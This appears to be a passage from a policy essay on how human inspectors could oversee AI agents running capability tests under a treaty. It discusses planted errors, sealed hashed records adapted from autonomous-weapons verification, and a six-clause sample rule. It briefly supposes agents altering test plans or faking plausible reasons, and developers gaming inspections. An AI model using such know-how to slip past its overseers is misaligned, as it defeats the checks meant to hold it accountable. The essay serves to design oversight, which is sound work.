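Summaries are a poor substitute for complete transcripts, and inspectors who accept them from a developer probably save less time than it seems. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that giving an automated auditor full transcripts raised the share of known flaws it found in one benchmark from 83.3 to 91.7 percent. The effect was inconsistent on another benchmark, where only summaries were available.

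### Showing that an inspector used judgment

A signature shows that somebody signed. To show that an inspector thought about the matter, the inspectorate could combine four kinds of evidence.

- *Decision logs* record what the inspector saw, for how long, and what they decided. An inspector who approved 40 changes in four minutes can't have considered them properly. But a log can't tell careful reading from an open window on a screen while its reader makes coffee.
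- *Planted errors* measure whether the inspector notices faults. A separate team adds faulty transcripts to the sample and removes them from the results afterwards. It can also submit a bad request, for example to drop the twelve hardest tasks because they are "redundant".
- *Written reasons* should be specific enough to be wrong. "I reviewed the evidence and agree" is worthless. "I rejected the explanation of a broken tool because the same tool worked in task 114" is something another person can check. Since an agent could write such a sentence too, inspectors should also have to defend their reasons in person.
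- *Recorded refusals* show whether inspectors can say no, and whether the management then reverses them.

Planted errors are the most informative, because they measure how often the inspector notices a fault, which the sampling formula leaves out. Suppose the team adds 20 faulty transcripts to the 299, which takes two more hours of reading, and the inspector finds 10. The inspector seems to notice about half of such faults, so the chance of finding a real one is closer to 78 percent than 95. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, but the inspectorate can narrow that range by combining results from many inspections.

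However, the team can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so an inspector might catch all 20 planted errors and still miss a trick that nobody at the inspectorate has seen.

*AutoAnalysis* shows how easily a small check can reassure people. Its agents screened 15,495 records and selected the papers with little human help. The researchers then checked samples of 30 papers at three stages. By the same formula, a sample of 30 has a 95 percent chance of including a faulty paper only if at least 9.5 percent of the papers are faulty. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as a sanity check and say that larger independent audits are needed. An inspectorate should be equally open about the limits of its own samples.

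### Sealed records for weapons

Before the Geneva talks began, two scientists from ICRAC, the group that wants to restrict autonomous weapons, proposed a treaty that would require a human decision for each use of force (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*). They realised that nobody could verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous mode, since making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous might take only flipping a software switch. So they wanted to show after an attack that a person had ordered it.

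Their system would work roughly like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, their hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to examination, calculates a *hash* of this record and adds the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, but doesn't reveal what the record contains.
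3. The state keeps the record, and the treaty organisation collects the hashes during inspections.
4. Another glass box on the weapon notes when it fires. The command must have come first.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the state produces the record, and the organisation checks it against the hash.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine inspections of the places where armed forces build and keep such weapons, and national intelligence to reveal large secret programmes. They think this would be enough to convince states that cheating isn't worth the risk.

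Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. I would add that the system can't show how much thought went into the command. Their treaty deals with this partly by imposing duties on commanders and operators. The commander must have enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must refuse to use a weapon that doesn't give them positive control. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to start an attack, and another to select the target if there was any ambiguity. They had noticed that the American definition of target selection left unclear whether an operator had to pick out a target on the screen or could just say "Go".

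An inspectorate could borrow the sealed records almost unchanged. They would be especially useful for showing the order of events. If the inspector's conclusion is hashed before the system releases the agents' draft, the inspector can't have copied the draft unless somebody leaked it. The hashes would also protect secrets, because a developer could keep transcripts with dangerous biological details on its own premises while the inspectorate kept only the hashes. If the developer later claimed to have lost the transcripts, that would have to count against it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation.

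The demand for information that doesn't depend on a machine is harder to apply to inspection. If it covered every grade, inspectors would again have to do the 2,000 hours of reading. It makes more sense for a few steps where a mistake would affect the whole result, such as identifying the model. The duty to hold fire is easier to adapt. An inspector who lacks the evidence for a conclusion should refuse to give one and explain in the finding what was missing.

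### A short sample rule

An agreement could express most of this in six clauses. The numbers are as arbitrary as those in the invented inspection.

1. An inspector is a human being. A test consists of all runs of one model under one approved plan, and lasts no more than 14 days.
2. Inspectors choose what to test and establish which model they are testing.
3. Agents may run and grade the test. They may change the plan only in ways that it lists. An inspector must approve any other change before it takes effect.
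4. Inspectors read at least one transcript from every task, and a random sample of a size that the plan sets according to the distance between the score and the limit. They need not read more than 3,000 transcripts.
5. Two inspectors separately record their conclusions and reasons before seeing any that an agent has written. They then write the finding, whichever side of the limit the model is on. It states the results, their uncertainty and what the inspectors could not check, but not whether a state has broken the agreement.
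6. The inspectorate seals a record of every approval, refusal and reason. It sends the finding to all parties within 30 days of the start of the test.

The clauses name acts and say nothing about "meaningful" or "appropriate" control.

### Would the rule survive the arguments in Geneva?

The rule doesn't need to define an autonomous agent, because it applies to whatever software the inspectorate uses. This avoids most of the trouble with the terms "identify", "select" and "operating together". The rule also meets Türkiye's concern about mission changes, because the third clause lets agents act freely within limits that a person has already authorised. But lawyers could still argue about what it takes to "establish" which model is under test, such as whether comparing the files is enough or inspectors must also interview the engineers. The inspectorate would need a manual for such questions.

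*Interests.* Governments have less reason to resist the sample rule than a limit on weapons, because the rule restricts only the inspectorate's own staff and software. They have more reason to resist the treaty's limit on dangerous models. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch as saying that the United States pushes for voluntary guidelines when it wants to preserve its military and technological lead, including in cyber and space matters. If she is right, the United States might accept all six clauses and still reject the treaty that contains them.

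In Geneva, the United States and Russia reportedly removed a requirement for people to review targets. In an inspection, a government with something to hide might instead want more human review, because it could delay a finding by months by demanding that inspectors read every transcript. The limit of 3,000 transcripts and the 30-day deadline are there to prevent this.

No treaty regulates inspections by AI agents, so nobody can argue that existing law already covers them. Russia's position is that each state should choose its own forms of control. That would let every country apply its own standard if national inspectors did the work, but it would be less of a problem if the inspectors worked for an international body. Access to company secrets would be a more likely obstacle. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that nothing in the Geneva report should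 require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and governments would surely say the same about their AI companies. Sealed records answer part of this objection, but inspectors can't confirm which model they are testing without access to its files.

If the negotiators decide by consensus, any state can veto the treaty itself, however the rule is worded, but the rule can limit later vetoes. The sixth clause sends the finding to every party without a vote, so an accused government can't block it. The treaty could also put the numbers in the manual and let a majority of the parties change them. Otherwise a single objector could keep the limit at 3,000 transcripts long after better agents or better ways of cheating had made it obsolete.
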